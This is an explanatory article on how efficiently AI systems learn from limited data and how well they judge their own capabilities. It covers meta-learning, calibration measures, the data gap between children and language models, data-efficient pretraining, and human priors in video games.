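# Learning from little data and knowing one's own limits: how far AI systems can do either

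## Two questions and how they are measured

Two questions apply to anything that learns: how much experience it needs to learn something new, and whether it can tell what it can and cannot do. In artificial intelligence (AI), both questions mostly concern neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes to fit data. A child learns to talk from tens of millions of words, while large language models, the networks behind chatbots, train on trillions. These models can also sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

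The measures for the first question come from machine learning, but many of those for the second come from weather forecasting, where people have been comparing stated probabilities with the actual weather for much longer.

### How much experience a learner needs

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It can be read from a learning curve, which plots the learner's score on fresh test cases against the number of training examples. If one learner reaches 75% correct with fewer examples than another, it is more sample-efficient at that level.

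An early experiment shows why the last three words matter. Thrun's 1995 conference paper, *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, tested several programs on telling a shoe from a pair of sunglasses in colour photographs. At first each program got one picture of each object. Programs that learned from those two pictures alone classified about 60% of new pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Three others had also received a hundred pictures of each of five different objects (a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a cola can and a book), and they reached about 75%. A fourth program with the same extra pictures reached only 62%, so the extra pictures did not help every method. None of them showed a shoe or sunglasses, so the programs could learn from them only how the picture of an object changes as the object turns or moves, or as the light shifts.

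With twenty training examples, most of the advantage was gone. An ordinary neural network scored 88.4%, and a version that also drew on the five other objects scored 90.8%. Another method that used extra pictures had led the ordinary network by about 15 points at the start, but now trailed it by almost seven. Which learner is more efficient therefore depends on the number of training examples.

It also depends on which examples one counts. The better programs learned to recognise a shoe from one picture of a shoe, but they had seen 502 pictures in all. The other pictures contributed to their prior, which is what a learner assumes or already knows before it sees the data for a new task. A prior can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner must find the one correct rule among 1,024, and each example eliminates half of the remaining rules. It needs ten examples. A learner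 that starts by assuming the rule is one of four needs only two, but if that assumption is wrong, it will never find the rule, however many examples it sees.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skills. He argues that a fair measure must control for both priors and experience, since enough of either can produce high skill with little ability to generalise. Most comparisons between people and machines meet this standard only in part, because nobody can list everything that evolution has built into a newborn or everything a language model has absorbed from its training text.

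### Learning how to learn

A prior can come from a designer, from evolution, or from earlier learning. Meta-learning builds a prior from earlier learning deliberately, by training a learner on many tasks so that it picks up a new task of the same kind faster. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this process as two loops. The inner loop works through the examples of a single task to learn it, and the outer loop works through the set of tasks to improve how the inner loop learns.

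Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write this as one optimisation nested inside another. Let θ stand for what the learner acquires on a single task, such as the weights of a network, and ω for how it learns, such as the weights it starts from or the rule by which it changes them. For each training task i:

The inner loop finds θᵢ(ω), the θ with the lowest error on the training examples of task i when the learner uses learning method ω.

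The outer loop chooses the ω that gives the lowest total error for θ₁(ω), θ₂(ω), θ₃(ω) and so on, measuring each on examples of its task that the inner loop did not use.

Without the held-back examples, the outer loop would favour a way of learning that only memorises. The inner loop uses ω but cannot change it. Once the outer loop has finished, the learner is given a new task and runs the inner loop alone. The inner loop need not change any weights. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a design in which the outer loop shapes a network's weights so that the network learns through its short-lived internal activity, and it continues to learn this way after the weights are frozen.

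Meta-learning is easy to confuse with transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task to help with another. Hospedales and colleagues distinguish meta-learning by its outer objective, which scores each candidate prior by how well the learner then does on further tasks. In ordinary transfer learning, the system is trained only to do well on the old task, in the hope that the result will be useful later. The programs in Thrun's experiment probably count as transfer learning under this stricter definition.

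The gain depends on new tasks resembling the old ones. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) gives a bound on how many tasks, and how many examples of each, a learner must see before a set of candidate rules that suits them all will very likely suit a new task from the same source. With too few training tasks, the outer loop can settle on a prior that fits those tasks and little else. Hospedales and colleagues call this meta-overfitting and describe it as relatively common.

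The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). It proposed that a system treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. The way the system improves its strategies could itself be improved, and so on. In the abstract, Schmidhuber says that the results did not demonstrate the self-reference he was after, and he partly blames the computers of the day. Hospedales and colleagues credit this early work with neural networks that read their own weights and predict changes to them. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, says instead that the thesis applied genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, to itself, and that the self-modifying networks followed in 1992. He is an interested party, but he is probably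 the better source on the dates of his own papers. By 1998 the subject had its own book, *Learning to Learn*, for which Thrun and Pratt (1998) wrote the introduction. Under Thrun's broad working definition, a learner learns to learn if it gets better at tasks from some family as the number of tasks it has seen grows.

### Whether a learner knows what it can do

Self-assessment can be measured once a system attaches a probability to its own success. The system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it gives 70% turn out to be right. A single claim cannot show this, because a 70% claim that fails may still have been sensible. Measuring calibration requires collecting many claims, grouping them by stated probability, and comparing that probability with the share of claims in each group that were right.

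Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, did this for 85 rain forecasts at the United States Weather Bureau. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts that put its chance below 20%, which is reasonable, but only half of those that put its chance at 80% or more. The forecasters could evidently tell wetter days from drier ones, but their highest probabilities were too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

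Expected calibration error reduces such a table to one number. For each group, or bin, it takes the gap between the average stated probability and the actual share of successes, ignoring the sign. It then averages these gaps, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls it the common measure of miscalibration. Mean overconfidence is a cruder figure, which Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, compute by subtracting a model's true success rate from the rate it predicted.

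The Brier score measures the error on each claim separately, then averages the results. If p is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), the score is the average of (p − o)² over all claims, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original figures are twice as large because he added up the errors for rain and for no rain. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs, and the squared error has this property. If the true chance of success is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes the chance is 70% but states 100% can expect a score of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for stating 70%.

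Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of successes with confidence above a threshold against the share of failures above it, as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means every success got higher confidence than every failure.

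AUROC depends only on the order of the claims, so it cannot show that all of them are too high. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, therefore recommends using it with a calibration diagram. Calibration concerns how often the event happened after a given forecast, while discrimination, which AUROC measures, concerns how the forecasts differed between cases where the event happened and cases where it did not.

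Abstention is declining to answer or act, such as by saying "I don't know". A system can abstain whenever its confidence falls below some cutoff. Evaluating such a system requires both the share of tasks it attempts and its success rate on those tasks, because either figure alone is easy to game. For example, a system that attempts only the task it is most confident about may have a perfect success rate.

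### Ten tasks and two forecasters

Suppose a system attempts ten tasks and solves five. Two forecasters estimate beforehand its chance of solving each one. The constant forecaster says 50% every time. The overconfident forecaster says 90% for each of the five tasks the system solves and 70% for each of the five it fails.

| | Constant forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 0.50 | 0.80 |
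| Mean overconfidence | 0 | 0.30 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The constant forecaster is calibrated, since half of its 50% claims come true, but its forecasts don't help in choosing among the tasks. The five successes and five failures form 25 success-failure pairs. The constant forecaster ties on all of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, while the overconfident forecaster orders all 25 correctly.

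Their Brier scores are nonetheless identical. Every claim of 50% scores 0.5² = 0.25, whatever the outcome. The overconfident forecaster scores 0.1² = 0.01 on each success and 0.7² = 0.49 on each failure, which also average 0.25. The Brier score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating successes from failures, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were. For the overconfident forecaster, the penalty and the credit are both 0.25 and cancel. A Brier score alone therefore does not show whether a forecaster has no discrimination or has perfect discrimination but poor calibration.

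The bad scale is by far the easier fault to repair. Anyone who knew this forecaster's record could read its 90% as "yes" and its 70% as "no", which would reduce the Brier score to zero. No relabelling can do the same for a forecaster that always says 50%. A partial repair can mislead, because subtracting 30 points from every claim, so that the forecaster says 60% and 40%, reduces mean overconfidence to zero but leaves the expected calibration error at 0.40. Every 60% claim still comes true and every 40% claim still fails. Putting the original 70% and 90% claims into a single wide bin can also mislead, because it lowers the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.30 without changing the forecasts.

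Overconfidence causes harm when a system acts on its own estimates. In Barkan and colleagues' setup, a success earns one dollar and a failure loses one dollar, so a task is worth attempting if its chance of success is above 50%. A system that relied on the overconfident forecaster would attempt all ten tasks and earn nothing overall. With the cutoff at 80%, it would skip the five tasks it would fail and earn five dollars.

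Ten tasks are far too few to measure a real system, and the choice of tasks matters as much as their number. Almost any system will discriminate well on a mix of trivial sums and unsolved problems, but the same system may do little better than chance on tasks of similar difficulty.

### Before the attempt and after it

The timing of a confidence estimate also matters. In-advance confidence is an estimate of success made before attempting a task, and after-the-fact confidence is one made after producing an answer. A student uses in-advance confidence to decide which exam questions to tackle, and after-the-fact confidence when going back over a finished answer. In-advance confidence has to rest on a general sense of what one can do, and it helps most when the attempt takes a lot of effort or a failure does harm. After-the-fact confidence can draw on the answer and on how the work went, but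 it comes too late to save that effort. The distinction can blur in language models that reason at length before replying, because such a model may solve the task before giving its "advance" estimate. To avoid this, Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off in their single-step tests.

Researchers sometimes call a system with good self-assessment "self-aware". This usage goes back to KWIK ("knows what it knows"), a framework for "self-aware learning" in which the learner must either be right or admit that it doesn't know. Here the term means only accurate self-assessment and does not imply consciousness.

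The two questions are connected because a learner that can identify what it doesn't know can choose what to learn next, and may then need less data. Schmidhuber dates one version of this idea to 1990, when he paired two neural networks. One predicted the results of actions, and the other was rewarded for finding actions whose results the first still predicted badly.

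## Children and language models: the gap in data and attempts to narrow it

The claim that neural networks learn inefficiently usually rests on a word count. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes almost 12 million words a year and about 210 million by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He estimates that the leading language models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words, a difference too small to matter here.

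Dividing 10 trillion by 200 million gives 50,000, and dividing 100 trillion by 200 million gives 500,000. Patel's summary, "close to a million fold", therefore fits only the top of his range. Developers of recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, have reported training on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which implies a ratio of 75,000 to 200,000.

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) takes a million words a month as a soft upper bound on the speech around a child. That gives 60 million words by the age of five and about 200 million by 20. A young adult who has also read two or three books a week for years might reach 400 million. Children who grow up with little language around them may hear only 100,000 words a month, or six million by the age of five. The models of the time had trained on between 500 billion and a few trillion tokens,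 so the gap was a factor of roughly 1,000 to 100,000. Training sets have since grown about tenfold. According to *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025), a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words.

The low end of Frank's range may be more informative than the high end, because a child who hears a tenth as much language as another can still learn a new board game at school. Frank wrote in 2023 that language models trained on human-like amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations of a prompt.

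These ratios don't quite measure sample efficiency, which is how much data a learner needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Frank points out that researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help but give language models complex reasoning problems. A large model also learns dozens of languages and the contents of many professions, which accounts for some of its trillions of training tokens. Patel answers that models remain inefficient even after they have acquired this breadth. To add a single office skill, companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules, and the model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn another programming language with far less instruction. However, a trained model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its input, through in-context learning, so the comparison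 depends on how the model is taught.

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from current models. The rival explanation is that the comparison is unfair because people start with better priors, take in far more than words and have larger brains. They may also rehearse actions with an internal world model, a learned model that predicts what an action will do. Much of this rival explanation can be tested with arithmetic.

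### What the senses add

Word counts leave out what children see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including this sensory experience would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still well below what the models get from text alone.

Counting the data the eyes send to the brain gives a very different result. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a human eye sends about ten million bits a second. Both eyes see nearly the same scene, so together they supply perhaps 1.2 times as much information as one. A child is awake for some 200 million seconds before the age of 12, so the total by then is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. Forty trillion tokens of text, at about four bits each, hold 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, a 12-year-old has taken in 15 times as much data as a large language model trained on that much text.

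The two estimates differ by a factor of at least several hundred because there is no agreed unit of visual data. Signals from the eye are highly repetitive, so someone who looks at a blank wall for a minute receives 600 million bits but learns almost nothing. Patel does not show how he derived his smaller figure, but he must have assumed that these repetitive signals can be heavily compressed.

Blindness can help test the sensory explanation. Vision probably supplies nearly all of this sensory stream, so a person blind from birth receives only a small fraction of it. Patel argues, without citing a study, that blind and deaf people nevertheless have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that billions of sensory tokens therefore can't be what makes people smart. His argument is persuasive about volume, since a learner that depended on it should do much worse without most of the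 data. But the senses may still matter in another way. A blind child handles objects, moves about and hears people name the cup it is holding, while a model trained only on text has none of these experiences.

Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is less convincing, because sign languages are full languages and a deaf child of signing parents can follow conversation all day. If signs are counted as words, the total may be no smaller.

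How children gather their data may matter more than how much they get. Caroline Rowland and her colleagues take this view in a framework described by the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. Toddlers crawl towards new toys, put them in their mouths and point at whatever interests them, so they keep creating new occasions to learn. Their senses also give them coordinated cues about what a word refers to. Their view is plausible, and Frank also lists social interaction among his candidate explanations. But the framework draws together existing evidence, and experiments would be needed to find out how much of the gap in words curiosity and conversation can make up for.

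### Priors from a lifetime and from a genome

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have needed many millions of miles. Patel argues that the teenager has used at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed, even counting the 16 years the teenager has already spent watching things move.

A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven roughly ten billion miles with its driving software switched on. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times as long as the teenager has been awake. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, which at the same speed is less than seven million hours, or about 70 times as long. The comparison is rough because neither figure equals the company's training data. Waymo, for example, adds billions of simulated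 miles.

Earlier experience therefore explains a good part of the gap in driving, but probably not all of it. If it explained the whole gap, engineers could give a general-purpose learning program the equivalent of 18 years of books, videos and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. Nobody has managed this, although it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. One possible reason is that the computer in the car has too little memory. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes, enough for at most about 32 billion weights, and a network with rich general knowledge might need many more. That limit would keep such a network out of the car, but it would not prevent a laboratory from demonstrating one in a data centre.

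Evolution is the other possible source of a prior. It would be the outer loop, and a lifetime would be the inner one. Patel objects that the human genome is too small to hold a pretrained model. He puts it at three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes.

The objection is even stronger than he makes it. The genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits and the total is 0.75 gigabytes. (A file that uses a whole byte for each letter takes three gigabytes.) For a brain with 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, storing just one bit per synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much. The genome is too small to specify the strengths of these connections, so evolution cannot have pretrained the brain in the way a company pretrains a model. The figure for protein-coding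 DNA adds little to the argument, because some of the remaining DNA controls when and where genes act, which is essential for growing a brain.

A prior can also be much shorter than a list of weights. The learner described earlier began by assuming that one of four particular rules, out of 1,024, was correct. That assumption takes only eight bits to write down, since there are 256 groups of four to choose from, and it reduces the number of examples needed from ten to two. A few well-chosen bits can replace a lot of data if they apply to everything the learner meets. Frank mentions two proposals of this kind. Infants may have innate knowledge of objects, agents and events, or their brains may have a structure that makes such knowledge quick to acquire.

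Patel accepts something similar. He suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define what the brain treats as an error. The size of the genome is therefore a much better argument against innate weights than against innate ways of learning. If evolution did supply a better way of learning, Patel is right that people are on a different curve, and the dispute is about whether engineers can find that curve too.

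### What size alone can buy

The brain may also be larger than any current language model. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses with the roughly five trillion parameters (weights) in a frontier model. Whether one synapse is equivalent to one parameter is very uncertain. But larger models need less text to reach a given level of performance, so perhaps making models larger would be enough to close the data gap.

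A scaling law puts a number on this. It is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of unfamiliar text:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the added loss from limited model size, and B/D^b is the added loss from limited data. The constants A, B, a and b come from the fit.

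The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed computing budget must trade size against data. At the best split, raising N by a tiny percentage and lowering D by the same percentage leaves the loss unchanged, which means that a·A/N^a equals b·B/D^b. The size penalty is then b/a times the data penalty, and the two add up to (1 + b/a)·B/D^b.

Now let N grow without limit. The size penalty vanishes, so the developer can cut the data until the data penalty alone equals the old total. If D′ is the smaller number of tokens, then

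B/D′^b = (1 + b/a)·B/D^b

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on Chinchilla, a language model, and has a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these exponents, making a model infinitely large would cut the data it needs by a factor of 8.5. Epoch AI, a research institute, refitted the Chinchilla data and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a factor of 7. Patel's figure of about ten is slightly too high. Chinchilla trained on about a trillion tokens, and dividing that by 8.5 still leaves 120 billion, which is 300 times Frank's highest estimate for a 20-year-old.

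A brain-sized model would achieve about half of this gain. Under the same formula, a compute-optimal model made 20 times larger, from Patel's five trillion parameters to 100 trillion, would need between a fifth and a quarter of the data.

The possible saving is larger for models trained past the compute-optimal point, and developers often train them that way because a small model is cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that Chinchilla's rule is 20 tokens per parameter, while current practice goes as high as 2,000. In general, the possible saving is a factor of (1 + r)^(1/b), where r is the ratio of the size penalty to the data penalty. Suppose a developer starts from the compute-optimal point and uses 100 times as many tokens without enlarging the model. The data penalty falls by a factor of 3.6, r rises from 0.82 to 3, and the possible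 saving rises from 8.5 to about 140, or about 180 with Epoch's exponents.

So size may explain considerably more of the gap than Patel's calculation suggests, at least for the smaller models, much of whose training text makes up for their small size. Even so, dividing the ratio of 75,000 by 140 leaves a ratio of more than 500.

Taking N to infinity also extrapolates the formula far beyond the training runs it was fitted to. It assumes that the training recipe stays the same, with mostly new text and the usual settings. A developer with only as many words as a child encounters would have to train a model on them many times, which the formula does not cover.

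### A child's ration of text

The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, fixes the amount of training text but lets entrants choose how to build and train their models. Its "strict" track allows 100 million words and its "strict-small" track allows ten million. By about the age of eight, a child has heard 100 million words at Frank's upper rate, or ten million at his lower rate. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may go through the text ten times and use as much computation as they like.

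The text is only partly what a child would hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that 39% of the text in the first edition was developmentally plausible and that the rest came partly from Wikipedia. Frank calls keeping the data fixed an effective research design, but he worries that even the best architecture might fail without coherent dialogue about the here and now. Transcripts of such dialogue exist, but the main collection is too small to train a large language model.

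The strict-small winner on the 2025 tests of language processing was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next word. Edman and Fraser, who built it, adjusted which words to hide as training went on. Other strong entries combined masking with next-word prediction. Masking probably suits scarce text because each new pass over a sentence can hide different words, giving the model something new to predict. Presenting the text in order from easy to hard, roughly as a parent might, has helped entrants little.

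One of the main tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. This is a sensible measure of what a learner has learned about syntax, but weak evidence about whether it could do what Frank's schoolchild does with a board game.

The challenge also has a scientific aim, which faces a stronger objection. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes both this aim and the engineering one, which is to find cheaper ways of training. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that with so little text, what a model becomes depends mostly on its architecture, optimiser and starting weights, which together act as its prior. If so, a successful entry shows that ten million words are enough for the test given some prior, but it gives no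 reason to think that children have the same prior. This objection hardly matters for the engineering aim.

Nearly all of this work has been in English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for BabyLM's fourth edition, adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Spending computation to save text

Developers had little reason to use text sparingly while they could always get more. That is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the web's text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold a year. They therefore asked how good a model one could train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation.

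They took 200 million tokens of web text, close to Patel's estimate for a human upbringing, and began with the obvious approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both helped at first but then made performance worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters ended up worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes through the text for each size.

The cause is overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. The model first learns patterns that hold for text in general, then also fits quirks specific to its training sentences. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, studied this in models trained on 10 to 100 million tokens. Loss on new text reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose, and larger models reached that point in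 fewer passes.

Regularisation, meaning any restraint on how closely a model can fit its training data, is the usual remedy. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. A weight then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, so general patterns tend to survive and the quirks of single sentences tend to fade. Their larger models needed a setting of 3.2, when standard practice is 0.1. With that change, bigger models were better again, and the loss followed

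loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the first term is already below 0.04. With so little text, further growth in a single model would bring hardly any improvement.

They also used an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Each model trains on the same text in a different order and starts from different random weights. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of infinite size.

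To see why, suppose that each model's squared error has two parts. One part, S, is common to all the members, because they share the same text and the same kind of architecture. The other, V, depends on each member's random start. If the ensemble has K members, averaging gives

error = S + V/K

Suppose the error of an ensemble of K models is S + V/K, with S at 0.3 and V at 0.2. One model then has an error of 0.5 and four have 0.35, and adding more can never bring the error below 0.3. Yang and colleagues derive this formula for a simplified kind of network, and show that in this setting V keeps growing with further training while S stays bounded. An ensemble can therefore train for longer than a single model before it begins to overfit. Averaging partly substitutes for weight decay, which would explain why Kim and colleagues got their best ensembles with about twice as many passes through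 the data and half as much weight decay as worked best for a single model.

They expressed the results as savings in data: how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe at 200 million tokens | Best loss (estimated) | Saving, extrapolated to unlimited size | Saving in a model they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
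| Weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The headline figure of 5.17 assumes an ensemble of infinitely many models, each infinitely large. The safer figure is 3.75, which was measured with an ensemble of five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

Running five models takes five times as much computation as running one, but a single model can be trained to keep most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained the ordinary way.

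Kim and colleagues also tried the approach on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, by training it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on four billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion averaged 39.2%. They report this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Ensembling contributed only about half of the gain over ordinary training on the smaller set. The rest came from repeating the text and updating the weights after smaller batches of examples. The starting model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so the experiment measures how much data it takes to add a skill, the kind of learning Patel finds so wasteful.

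### The Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the same idea into an open contest. Entrants train on 100 million tokens with no limit on computation, and the lowest loss on new text wins. In March 2026 the company announced that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched the loss an ordinary model would need a billion tokens to reach, ten times as many. Part of the gain came from running some of each model's middle layers several times, which added processing without adding weights.

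By June the figure was 12.9. In *q0*, a paper from Q Labs and Princeton, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reached it by building ensembles with less computation. Training eight models from scratch repeats much of the same early learning eight times, so they saved copies from a single training run instead. Each time the model settled, they saved a copy and then raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) so that the model moved away and settled on different weights. After an initial period, each copy also learned to match the predictions of the one before it. Finally, they used separate held-out text to decide how much each copy should count in the average.

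With 56 passes over the text, this method matched an ensemble of eight separate models that had used 256 passes in total. The results of the weighting step also fit the explanation based on shared and separate errors. When limited to eight copies, the procedure selected only two of the eight that were best individually and filled the other six places with weaker copies that made different mistakes.

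The record run made 960 passes, so it processed 96 billion tokens to do as well as an ordinary model that had read 1.3 billion once. This is worthwhile only if text is far scarcer than computation. Kim and colleagues used a different baseline, so the 12.9 does not mean that q0 is more than twice as good as their method. Slowrun models have 18 parameters for every token, about 360 times as many as Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for. The 12.9 therefore already includes the effect of model size and cannot be multiplied by the 8.5 from the scaling law.

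It is uncertain whether savings like these would hold at the scale of a commercial model. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens of text. As the amount of text increases, their fitted curves for the different recipes fall at almost the same rate, which would make the saving roughly constant at any scale. But each curve is fitted to four points, several of which are themselves extrapolations, and Kim and colleagues expect the fits to be noisy. Even a constant saving would leave most of the gap. The 12.9-fold saving makes 100 million tokens as useful as about 1.3 billion, and the smallest of the recent open training sets mentioned above is more than 10,000 times larger than 1.3 billion tokens.

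The models are also still weak. The best ensemble in Mandal and colleagues' paper answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would score about 25%. It was trained on 100 million tokens, which at Frank's upper rate is about what a child has heard by the age of six. Few six-year-olds would do well on ARC-Easy either, and until researchers give children and models the same tests, nobody can say how much of the gap these methods have closed.

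## Unfamiliar video games: people, Atari agents and ARC-AGI-3

Researchers can give a person and a program the same unfamiliar video game without instructions and measure the experience of both in actions, such as key presses. They can also redraw the game so that a particular piece of prior knowledge no longer helps, whereas it is hard to rule out the effect of prior knowledge when studying a child learning to talk.

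### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, began with a small game in which a robot climbs ladders and platforms to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 key inputs. Another forty played the same game with meaningless textures instead of pictures and took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning program, which tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. It took about four million inputs on either version. The program therefore needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did with the original pictures, and about 600 times as many with the meaningless textures.

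The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. Players were told to finish quickly, but not what the goal was. A different group of 120 people played each version, and the layout and shortest route were the same in all of them.

| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
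| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as a coin for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

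Reversing the arrow keys, or turning the game on its side so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes. The most general priors were the most valuable. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door, compared with nearly all in the original. Players could still see that the blocks were worth visiting. The decoys removed that clue too. Players also relied heavily on the assumption that similar-looking things behave alike.

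Dubey and colleagues checked whether the modified games were simply harder for any learner by running their program on similar versions of the small game. Removing the meanings of objects, the objects themselves or the look of the platforms did not significantly affect its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network applied the same filters to every part of the picture, which built in the prior that similar things look alike.

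These results show that priors account for much of people's advantage, but not all of it. Removing the visual cues slowed people by a factor of about 11. (The true factor may be larger, since many players gave up and the time limit was 30 minutes.) Even so, 20 minutes at roughly 3,000 inputs a minute is only 60,000 inputs, and the game was too large for the learning programs of the time to solve at all. Some of the remaining advantage must come from priors too, because players still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues removed the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys together, they struggled to finish the game themselves, despite having played hundreds of times before.

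Prior knowledge can also lower a player's score. In another small game, people saw a princess and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building the assumptions in

If priors make people fast, a program with similar priors should be fast too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tested this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) with a program called EMPA. It assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, that each kind moves in its own way, that contact between two kinds has some effect, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other, and that certain conditions win or lose the game. A complete set of these rules is a theory of the game, and with ten kinds of object there are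 more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories.

EMPA scores the theories by Bayes' rule:

probability of a theory, given what happened ∝ probability of what happened, given the theory × prior probability of the theory

EMPA raises the probability of theories that predicted the last few events well and lowers the probability of the others. It uses the most probable theory to simulate the game and search for a winning sequence of actions. When it doesn't yet know enough to win, it plans to bring together two kinds of object that it has never seen touch, since it will learn the most from that contact.

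A few hundred well-chosen actions can be enough to find the right theory among 3.6 × 10³⁷. That number is about 2¹²⁵, so 125 observations would be enough if each eliminated half of the remaining theories.

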